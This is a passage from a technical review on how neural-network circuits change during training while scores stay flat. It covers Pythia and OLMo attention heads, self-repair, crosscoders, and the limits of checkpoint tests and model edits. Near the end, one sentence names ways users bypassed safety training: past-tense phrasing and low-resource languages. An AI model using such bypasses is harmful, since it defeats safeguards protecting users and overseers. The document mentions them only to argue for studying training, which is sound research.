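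Wu and Lo suggest that some hard questions contain a distraction that models learn to follow before they learn to resist it. For example, smaller models seemed to overlook the "doesn't" in a question about where heat doesn't flow from. This behaviour resembles that seen in the naming task, where copying matured before suppression, but the scores don't establish that two circuits compete, or that the same kind of circuit causes errors on different questions.

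The pattern is also less general than one might infer from the average curves. It did not appear on three benchmarks, including ARC and HellaSwag, where performance improved steadily with scale. When Wu and Lo scored by accuracy, performance on the hard questions no longer followed a clear U shape, because accuracy on the hardest ones dropped to nearly zero and stayed there.

The way they sorted the questions may create part of the pattern. They counted a question as hard if models below the point of rapid improvement did badly on it. Suppose the smallest models spread their probability evenly across the options, medium-sized ones have an arbitrary bias towards certain options, and larger ones lose that bias. Even if all the questions were equally difficult, those where the bias happened to favour the right option would count as easy, and their scores would rise and then fall. The rest would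 count as hard, and their scores would fall and then rise. A fairer test would use difficulty ratings from people instead of from the models on the curve.

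## Steady or rising scores over changing components

On the naming task, Pythia models recover from their early dip and then score well for the rest of training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined the models over 300 billion tokens of training and found that individual attention heads kept gaining and losing roles, even while the scores made the circuit look settled. Their main finding, however, was that the algorithm these heads carry out hardly changed.

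### Heads that change roles

Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion. Besides the naming task, they used a "greater-than" task, in which a model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. Another task tested whether a model picks the pronoun that fits a name, and another whether it picks the verb form that agrees with its subject.

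Once a model began to learn a task, its score rarely fell. Only the weakest model declined markedly, getting worse at verb agreement towards the end of training. The naming and pronoun scores were logit differences, which can keep rising after accuracy reaches 100 per cent, so a ceiling on the scale does not explain why they held steady.

The attention heads were less steady than the scores. A name-mover head attends to the right name and copies it. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began doing this after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. A successor head promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", which helps with the greater-than task. The model's main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost this behaviour late in training, just as the behaviour grew stronger in head 0 of layer 11. Self-repair, in which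 other components compensate for one that stops contributing, might explain why the scores held up, but Tigges and colleagues did not test this.

They also measured how much the circuits at different checkpoints overlapped. Circuits in larger models were more stable, but the pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Some of this change may be noise, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits when they searched the same checkpoint repeatedly. Noise is less likely to explain the change in successor heads, because one head lost that role as another gained it.

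### A stable algorithm

To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the fully trained 160-million-parameter model does the naming task:

1. Induction heads detect that a name has occurred before. In larger models, duplicate-token heads help with this.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
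3. Name-mover heads copy the other name, while copy suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated one.

At each checkpoint, they identified which heads filled each role. They then measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step, using path patching, which alters a component's output only along the route to chosen later components. They divided the effect of disrupting the identified heads by the effect of disrupting every component that could influence the same step.

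Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed stable in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with no dramatic shifts when individual heads changed roles. They were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the name-mover and copy suppression heads. On this task, then, the algorithm persists while the components that carry it out change. Editing head 6 in layer 4 to change how the model copies names would have targeted the right head at 20 billion tokens and the wrong one at 40 billion, even though the description of the algorithm was right at both points.

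The test only checks for an algorithm that the researchers already knew, and a share just above 50 per cent is consistent with a second mechanism that contributes steadily. But the stable shares rule out a complete replacement like the one in the Omniglot networks.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that researchers can often learn about earlier and later checkpoints from a circuit found in a finished model. They caution that the four tasks are simple enough for small models to learn. Harder tasks may allow more kinds of algorithms, so a model might switch between them. All the models came from one family and had the same training data, so other families may behave differently.

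### From induction heads to function vector heads

For prompts with worked examples, training seems to change more than which heads are involved. Given the prompt "France: Paris, Spain: Madrid, Japan:", an induction head cannot supply "Tokyo", because the word is not there to copy. The model has to infer that the task is to name capitals. Function vector heads help by producing a vector that encodes the task. If researchers average these heads' outputs over many prompts for one task, then add the result to the residual stream on a prompt whose examples are useless, the model can often do the task anyway.

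Yin and Steinhardt used a similar idea to find these heads. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts. The head's function vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. They measured the induction score with the usual test on a repeated random string.

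In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent on both the induction score and the function vector score. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. The scores were still correlated. Function vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

This correlation can make ablation results misleading. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy on prompts with examples more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared any induction head that was also among the top function vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell only about as much as it did when random heads were removed. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot. Earlier studies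 may therefore have attributed to induction heads an effect that came from the few heads that score high on both measures. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

These results apply to accuracy on prompts with examples. On Olsson and colleagues' loss-based measure, induction heads matter more than function vector heads in the larger models, but the gap shrinks as models grow. In the smallest models, removing either kind has no more effect than removing random heads.

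### Does one kind of head grow out of the other?

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly, while function vector scores rose slowly until the end of training. The function vector heads that began as induction heads at first scored about as high on induction as the dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores fell gradually as their function vector scores rose.

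Few-shot accuracy (accuracy on prompts with a few examples) started to improve when the induction heads appeared and then rose gradually. Someone looking only at this curve would probably assume that a single mechanism was steadily improving. However, the study covered only eight checkpoints per model, so it could have missed a brief jump.

Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads, which replace them because they handle these tasks better. This would explain why induction heads turn into function vector heads but not the reverse, why function vector heads appear later and in somewhat deeper layers, and why finished models can do without pure induction heads. It does not explain the function vector heads that never had a high induction score.

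The second explanation is that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention is divided among several functions, even though it still performs induction. This explains the correlation between the scores. But it also suggests that function vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, and removing those heads does serious damage to performance.

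The first explanation fits the evidence better, but it remains a conjecture, because one mechanism appearing before another does not show that the second depends on the first. In the small Omniglot network, in-context learning came before the hybrid strategy, yet the hybrid developed on nearly the same schedule when Singh and colleagues blocked in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt suggest the equivalent experiment of removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

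### Three circuits on one task

*In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses a small transformer, which makes it easier to follow how a network learns to infer a task. Each input contains four labelled items, followed by a fifth whose label the network has to predict. Each of the three tasks assigns labels to the same 64 classes of item differently. The fifth item may not be among the four examples, so the network has to work out from them which task applies.

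With one attention head in each of its two layers, the network improved in three distinct steps, and its attention patterns changed at each one:

| Phase | Accuracy | What the network uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The fifth item alone |
| 2 | About 75% | The fifth item and the labels in the input, without their pairing |
| 3 | 100% | Each item together with its label |

In the first phase, the network can only guess among the labels that the item has under the three tasks. It is less obvious why labels help when the network ignores which item each one belongs to. Suppose there are two tasks and $K$ items, and no two items share a label within a task. The fifth item then has two candidate labels. If one of them appears in the input, it belongs to another item, so the other candidate must be right. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and the network guesses correctly half the time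 otherwise, so its accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}.$$

The formula gives an accuracy of 79 per cent for 8 items, 63 for 16 and 56 for 32. Minegishi and colleagues trained networks that could form only this circuit, and the measured accuracies closely matched the formula.

With 128 items the formula gives 51.6 per cent, hardly better than the 50 per cent that the first circuit achieves. A circuit could therefore form and be replaced by another with almost no change in accuracy. In the three-task version, networks trained on 128 or 256 classes seemed to go straight from the first phase to the third. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to the small gain, but the accuracy curve alone can't show whether the middle circuit formed. Testing the network with labels shuffled among the examples may help, because the middle circuit still works under those conditions. In their experiments,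 accuracy on this test rose when the middle circuit formed.

Adding a second head to each layer removed the steps from the accuracy curve. One head settled into the pattern from the first phase while the other developed the pattern from the third. At around step 30,000, the second head passed through a pattern like the middle circuit's, and its attention shifted abruptly while accuracy rose smoothly. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the same could happen in large language models, which have many heads and smooth loss curves. This is a reasonable guess, but the attention patterns they report for the two-head network don't show how much the temporary circuit contributed to the answers.

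### A handover among three heads

Ablations at successive checkpoints give more direct evidence in a language model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests Pythia-1B on strings of nested brackets, where the model has to predict the right closing bracket. The score is the logit of the right bracket minus that of a randomly chosen wrong one. Pythia-1B learns this skill gradually and incompletely, and its final accuracy with four types of bracket is about 60 per cent.

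Three heads in layer 7 help identify which type of bracket needs closing. This table gives the drop in score on strings with two types of bracket when Ji and colleagues removed each head. A negative number means the score improved without the head.

| Training step | Head 4 | Head 5 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3,000 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
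| 32,000 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| 143,000 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.22 |

Of the three heads, only head 4 helped at step 1,000. Head 5 had the largest effect at step 3,000, and by the end only head 2 helped. Head 4 became harmful, then useful, then harmful again. A researcher who ablated head 4 at step 1,000 and assumed from the rising score that it still helped at step 3,000 would have been wrong, because by then it was harmful.

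The eight heads in layer 0 changed in a way that is harder to detect, this time on strings with four types of bracket. Ji and colleagues compared the effect of removing all eight heads together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

| Training step | All eight removed together | Sum of eight separate removals |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
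| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, removing heads one at a time had little effect overall, although the group as a whole was essential. By the end of training, at step 143,000, the separate effects added up to almost the joint effect, so the heads compensated less for one another. The intact model scored 3.55 at the earlier step and 3.54 at the later one. Comparing these scores would have given no reason to suspect a change, and someone who ablated heads singly at step 32,000 might have concluded that layer 0 was irrelevant.

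The size of the joint effect depends on how the heads are ablated. These figures come from setting their outputs to zero. In a separate test on the finished model, zeroing all eight heads lowered the score by 1.78, but replacing their outputs with the average for each position lowered it by only 0.14. On these strings, the later layers therefore depend largely on the group's average output, not on information about the particular string. Some of the change during training may reflect how much the rest of the network relies on that average output. On brackets in natural text, the drops were closer, at 2.28 with zeroing and 1.69 with averaging.

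### Benchmark jumps when the training data change

Scores can also jump because the developers change the training data. OLMo-2-1B trains on about 4 trillion tokens of general text, then on a curated mixture in a short final stage while the learning rate falls. During this stage, accuracy rose from 2 to 37 per cent on addition, from 27 to 60 per cent on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 38 to 98 per cent on multiple-choice questions about a colour named in the prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, attribute these jumps to the curated data, which probably contain more material like the benchmarks.

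A rise from 38 to 98 per cent on a benchmark curve looks like a circuit forming, whether the model has learned a new circuit or has learned the multiple-choice format and started to apply an ability it already had.

At ten checkpoints, Li and Subramani identified the tenth of the model's heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each prompt. They then measured reuse, the average share of these components that appeared for at least 95 per cent of prompts on the same task. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent, then fell to between 0 and 26 per cent, depending on the task, for most of the remaining general training. In the final stage, it rose to about 30 per cent on the colour questions and fell to 7 per cent on the naming task.

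Accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions stayed near chance for most of the general training, while reuse fell. The model therefore relied most consistently on the same components when it could not yet do these tasks. High reuse at that stage probably reflects processing that the model applied to almost any prompt, rather than a mature circuit.

The clearest sign of a change in the final stage comes from the naming task. Li and Subramani compared the accuracy lost when they removed the task's circuit with the accuracy lost when they removed random components of the same number and type. The difference was 50 to 70 per cent of the intact model's accuracy from 9 billion tokens until the end of general training, but only 9 to 13 per cent after the final stage. The model may have come to depend less on these shared components, but the difference would also shrink if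 random removals had become more damaging. Removing even a few random components does considerable harm because the model has only 272.

A more basic problem is that these circuits may not be specific to particular tasks. In five other models, Li and Subramani found that removing one task's circuit hurt the other tasks almost as much as its own. With the search method they also used on OLMo, the two effects differed by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Most circuits shared many of the same MLP layers. So although the components that matter in OLMo do change, those changes may reflect general-purpose processing more than how the model does addition or tracks names.

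### When circuits and behaviour move together

Some studies of continual pretraining, in which developers train a finished model further on new text, find a much closer match between circuits and behaviour. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) taught several models facts about fictional people, such as where each one studied and worked. At each checkpoint they extracted a circuit for recalling these facts, ran it without the rest of the model, and counted how often the right answer was among the circuit's ten most likely tokens. The circuit's score rose steadily until it approached its maximum, and the whole model showed the same patterns.

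The circuits also became more like the final one as training continued. Early on, importance became concentrated in fewer connections. This process slowed after a turning point, which came at the first epoch in two models and at the fourth and seventh in the others. Most further improvement then came from refining existing connections. To test whether the choice of connections mattered, Ou and colleagues ran later checkpoints of GPT-2 Small using only the connections selected at an earlier or later point. Connections selected after the turning point eventually performed 54 per cent better, on average, than those selected before it. A steadily rising curve reflected the development of these circuits fairly well, especially after the turning point.

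*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) applied similar methods to updated Wikipedia articles and found that knowledge was less stable. The training loss fell steadily, but the models repeatedly learned facts about people and places and then forgot them. Over 100 epochs of training on the 100 main articles, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's recall peaked at about 38 per cent between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to 20–23 per cent.

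In the standard ten-epoch run of the same model, Mousavi and colleagues found that the circuits' performance also rose and fell, closely following the model's recall. This is evidence against the idea that behaviour and circuits routinely diverge. The circuit extracted at epoch 7, when the model's recall was highest, matched recall most closely and also performed best at that epoch, but circuits extracted before training and at the end did best in the last epochs. The researchers also built the circuits from a single type of question, about countries' heads of state, whereas the recall score covers 1,000 questions on many subjects.

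Although the scores matched closely, the overlap between the original circuit and the extracted ones dropped sharply after the first epoch and continued to fall. Two quite different circuits could both follow the model's recall closely, because the search selects connections that help to produce the model's answers, and running a circuit alone also tests behaviour. The results of Mousavi and colleagues support using a change in recall as a sign that the circuit has changed, but not using stable recall as a sign that it hasn't.

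The two studies may differ because of what the models had to learn. Most of the facts in Ou and colleagues' study were new and about invented people, while an updated article can contradict what a model has already learned. If so, a rising score is a better guide to the circuit when a model learns something new than when it has to replace an old answer.

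## Measurements that can replace the curve, and their limits

Researchers can use several other measurements to follow a mechanism, and not just a score, through training. Each has different requirements and can mislead in different ways.

| Measurement | What it can detect | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic evaluation | Which of several known mechanisms controls the answers | A rival mechanism that someone already suspects | A third mechanism can give the same answers |
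| Progress measure | A circuit growing before the score moves | A detailed account of the circuit | It misses mechanisms outside that account |
| Ablation at every checkpoint | When the network starts or stops depending on a component | Candidate components and a score well above chance | Other components can compensate |
| Swapping weights between checkpoints | Which layer or head is responsible for a change | Saved weights from one training run | Parts from different checkpoints may not fit together |
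| Splitting the loss | Skills learned at different times, without naming them first | Frequent checkpoints and heavy computation | Someone still has to interpret the groups it finds |
| Shared feature dictionary | Features that appear, fade or change in importance | Activations or weights from every chosen checkpoint | Results depend on which checkpoints go in |

Diagnostic evaluations are the easiest to run, because they only require testing the network on new questions. The Flip test, for example, showed that the small Omniglot network had stopped copying from its context. Progress measures can detect a circuit earlier, while it is still too weak to change any answers. But two of these measures, restricted and excluded loss, require a known circuit, so they were available only in hindsight and could not have predicted the jump in test accuracy during training. The local learning coefficient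 doesn't require a known circuit, but it measures the complexity of the whole network, so it can't identify which mechanism changed.

Ablations and weight swaps also depend on researchers choosing the right components to test. Splitting the loss and building a shared dictionary are attempts to find changes that researchers didn't think to look for.

### Splitting the loss

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) introduce POLCA, a method that divides the loss in two ways. It tracks each token's loss separately, since different tokens improve at different times. It also divides each token's loss by direction of movement in the network's weight space, because predicting one token may require several skills.

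Let $\theta_t$ be the weights at checkpoint $t$, and let $b$ be one of a set of perpendicular directions. The change in the loss on token $x$ that comes from movement along $b$ is roughly

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

The first factor is the slope of the loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. POLCA adds a correction for curvature. Suppose the slopes along two directions are −3 and +2, and the weights move by 0.1 along each. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net drop of 0.1.

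Kangaslahti and colleagues used the directions in which the loss had the highest curvature at a series of checkpoints. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose over training, then grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways along each remaining direction.

They first tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well, but did not separate sums that require carrying a 1 from those that don't. POLCA found a group that consisted almost entirely of carries:

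| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a sudden change after the overall loss had flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The first column of results makes POLCA look somewhat better than it is, because POLCA groups tokens separately for each direction and so has more chances to produce a group that is nearly all carries. The second column doesn't have this problem because it is a share of all the groups. It supports the main claim that abrupt learning can continue after the overall curve has gone flat.

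The team then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, they could describe at least one group with one or two parts of speech. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

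POLCA finds skills without a prior hypothesis, but it doesn't identify the heads or MLP layers that implement them. A single direction may also mix several concepts. On average, the researchers excluded about half of the tokens for each direction because the loss on those tokens rose along it. Larger models would be harder to study this way because finding the directions takes a lot of compute and the method needs closely spaced checkpoints.

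### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns. Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint makes it hard to follow a feature over time. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that dictionaries trained with different random seeds learn partly different features, so matching features across dictionaries is error-prone.

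A crosscoder avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. It approximates the internal vector at checkpoint $\theta$ as

$$\hat a^{\theta}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\theta} + b^{\theta}.$$

The activation $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ responds to token $x$ and is the same at every checkpoint. The direction $d_i^{\theta}$ can differ between checkpoints, and $b^{\theta}$ is a constant vector. Training penalises unnecessary features, so $d_i^{\theta}$ shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. Its length therefore measures the feature's strength.

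*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each model. Most features that arose during training began to form around step 1,000, and most then lasted for over 60 per cent of the checkpoints. But a typical feature's direction after step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction before, and it kept rotating slowly until the end of training.

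Because of this rotation, a head from late in training may read information along a direction that a very early network doesn't use, so a failed weight swap wouldn't prove that the head lacks the ability. The successful transplant on the naming task used a checkpoint at step 2,000, after the sharpest change in direction.

Ge and colleagues also looked for features that affect verb agreement in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first. Then three features that respond to the intervening phrase or its ending each had the largest effect in turn. Removing a few dozen top features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it.

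Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared two or three checkpoints at a time in three models with about a billion parameters each. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50 per cent at 128 million training tokens to over 90 per cent at 4 billion, then remained stable to the end of the comparison at 286 billion. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would change the model's preference for the right verb. They then calculated what share of the feature's total effect belonged to each checkpoint:

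| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Many of the 100 most important features mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but many others mattered almost entirely at one or the other. So some of the features behind a flat score changed, as the attention heads did in Tigges and colleagues' work.

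These shares don't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones. A feature that lowered the margin by 1 at one checkpoint and raised it by 1 at the next would get equal shares and look unchanged, so researchers need the signed effects as well. Bayazit and colleagues also warn that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose, that labelling features is partly subjective, and that their gradient-based estimates don't guarantee that the effects are causal.

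Internal measurements can also give different times for when something forms. Ge and colleagues found that features for repeated sequences in Pythia-6.9B mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000, whereas Yin and Steinhardt dated induction heads in Pythia models to around step 1,000. This is probably because Yin and Steinhardt measured how whole heads behave on random strings, while Ge and colleagues measured one layer's response to ordinary text.

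### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced each layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's original top answer. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in that answer's logit. In some cases another attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less.

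Researchers had suggested that such self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause.

Self-repair can make a stable component look as if it is fading. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit throughout training, but later layers gradually become able to restore 70 per cent of what ablating the head removes. The measured effect of ablation would fall from 2.0 to 0.6.

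In GPT-2 small, the compensation on the naming task is even stronger. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) report that removing the three main name-mover heads lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. To find backups, they ablate each remaining head both in the intact network and after removing the main heads, and look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect in the second case. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact network.

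Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component while the network is intact. Measuring each component's contribution without ablation avoids self-repair, but can therefore miss backups. Their own method requires the researcher to already know the main heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair doesn't involve anything switching on. In their account, some components oppose a signal all the time, and removing the signal also removes the opposition. They tested four models on judging statements true or false. Instead of deleting the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, they adjusted the neurons' signal in steps from normal ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to reversed ($\lambda = -1$). They then modelled the contribution of each later component,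 such as a single neuron, as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

For example, a component with an own value of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of −1 contributes −0.5 normally and +0.5 once the signal is gone. Someone who compared only these two states might think a backup had switched on, even though the component followed the same rule throughout. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal became weak enough, then rise.

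Of the 81 components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the response at intermediate ones fairly well. They selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. On GPT-2 small's naming task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, so other kinds of compensation remain possible.

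Both kinds of change may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backup heads contributed more, while heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. An ablation curve over training would combine changes in the removed component, its backups and the components that oppose it.

### Several circuits for one mechanism

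Repeating the circuit search at each checkpoint is subject to the noise that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in their copying experiments. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text, added a control set drawn from the whole range, and ran three searches for each of the five sets in every model.

Circuits for rare words were consistently larger, but this may not mean that the model handles rare words differently. When the researchers exchanged internal activations between prompts from different frequency bands, the model could use them interchangeably. They found the same pattern in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. Their test could have missed accuracy differences of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and they did not check for specialisation inside individual components.

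Many studies test a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection from each of its components, including connections that the circuit search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

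Changing the search method can alter the circuit found more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani used two standard methods to find the important heads and MLP layers for the same tasks. On average, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A comparison across checkpoints is therefore only meaningful if the method and its settings stay fixed.

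### Scores near chance and gaps between checkpoints

Ablation reveals little about a task that the model can barely do. Suppose a model gets 27 per cent of four-option questions right, where guessing gives 25. Removing the whole mechanism should lower the score by only about 2 points, but the standard error on 200 questions, the number Li and Subramani used, is about 3 points. They found their ablation results for OLMo-2-1B hard to interpret for this reason. Logit differences can register smaller changes, but they may also reflect a general preference for certain answers.

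Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss a short-lived change. OLMo3-32B's collapse lasted less than 40 billion tokens. If checkpoints were a trillion tokens apart and a collapse that brief came at a random time, the chance of catching it would be at most 4 per cent.

Saving more checkpoints early in training helps because networks change fastest then. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that in two Pythia models, features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. Ge and colleagues accordingly took 20 of their 32 checkpoints from the first 10,000 of 143,000 steps. This schedule would still miss a brief event late in training, such as the one in OLMo3-32B.

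One compromise is to run quick tests often and save detailed analysis for the periods when something changes. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to those periods. Bayazit and colleagues compared models' internal activations between checkpoints and found that OLMo-1B's kept changing long after its accuracy had mostly levelled off.

### What a checkpoint test can assure

A developer might test a model partway through training and hope the result still holds at the end. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* recommends going further: monitoring training for early signs of unsafe behaviour and intervening before it develops. This works only if developers know which signs to look for and those signs predict later behaviour.

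Some evidence suggests that intermediate checkpoints can help with forecasting. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite earlier research in which such checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a finished model would memorise. Most features also persist once they form, which suggests that much of what a researcher finds at a late checkpoint will still be there at the end of training.

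The exceptions are serious enough to make a passed test weak assurance about the final model. Just before its final training stage, OLMo-2-1B would have seemed hardly able to add. A developer could also test a model during a temporary failure, like those of OLMo3-32B, and conclude that it lacks an ability it will soon regain.

Checkpoint tests are therefore most useful as warnings about what to examine in the finished model, and developers should repeat them after any change in the training data. Most of the evidence comes from simple tasks such as copying, grammar and arithmetic, so it offers little basis for estimating how often a checkpoint test would miss a dangerous behaviour. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for crucial failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.

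### Would an edit hold after further training?

Model editing changes the weights of selected components to alter a stored fact or a behaviour. An edit based on a circuit found at one checkpoint could stop working if other components come to perform the same function or if further training reverses the change.

Both are plausible, since heads changed roles during Pythia's training and the small Omniglot network could learn the same skill with different heads. Backup heads are a more immediate problem because they can preserve a behaviour as soon as someone removes the main heads, without further training.

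An edit should be more likely to target components that the model will keep using if it is made after the turning point that Ou and colleagues found in circuits for new facts. Facts that conflict with older knowledge can be less stable, so this may not apply to them.

The size of the edited parts also matters. When Li and Subramani looked at whole heads and MLP layers, a median of 89 per cent of the components that mattered for one prompt also mattered for at least half of the other prompts on that task. But removing those components harmed other tasks almost as much. Individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but a median of only 4 per cent of those that mattered for one prompt also mattered for at least half of the others. Editing whole heads and layers therefore risks side effects, and editing only the few neurons that prompts share may leave most of the computation unchanged.

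These experiments did not edit a trained language model and then resume training, so they give only indirect evidence on whether edits last. A direct test would edit one copy of a checkpoint, leave another unedited, train both on the same data, and compare their behaviour and circuits at intervals. If the edit stopped working, behavioural tests alone would not show whether training had removed it or produced another mechanism that bypassed it.

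### The case for studying training, and its cost

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI research focuses too much on finished models. Developers typically notice an unwanted behaviour after training and try to suppress it with more training or with filters. These fixes can be brittle. Users have bypassed safety training by phrasing a request in the past tense or writing it in a language with little training data.

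Biderman and colleagues want a theory that explains why training produces a behaviour. They propose judging progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a model's properties before training ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the properties developers want. Researchers can already predict training loss from model size and computing budget but are much less able to predict specific capabilities or biases. An explanation of the training process would also apply to every model it produces, while a circuit analysis of one finished model may not apply even to the same model trained with another random seed.

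The obvious objection to these measurements is that they cost money a developer could spend on examining the final model more thoroughly, since that is the only model people use. A crosscoder's computing and memory requirements grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The largest one that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has 32 checkpoints and 98,304 features. It has about 4.8 billion weights, roughly 30 times as many as the model itself, and covers only one layer. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA only on models of up to 40 million parameters.

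Smaller comparisons take a manageable amount of compute. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder for a billion-parameter model took about 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. They expect difficulties with many comparisons on models above 7 billion parameters. Diagnostic evaluations take even less compute. Biderman and colleagues also argue that the research can pay for itself, because a reliable prediction can prevent a failed training run.

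That argument is convincing for cheap tests that might reveal a problem early. It is less convincing for detailed analysis of very large models, which is much more expensive and has not yet been shown to save anything. But developers who examine only the final model and find a problem may be unable to tell when it arose or which change in training would have prevented it.
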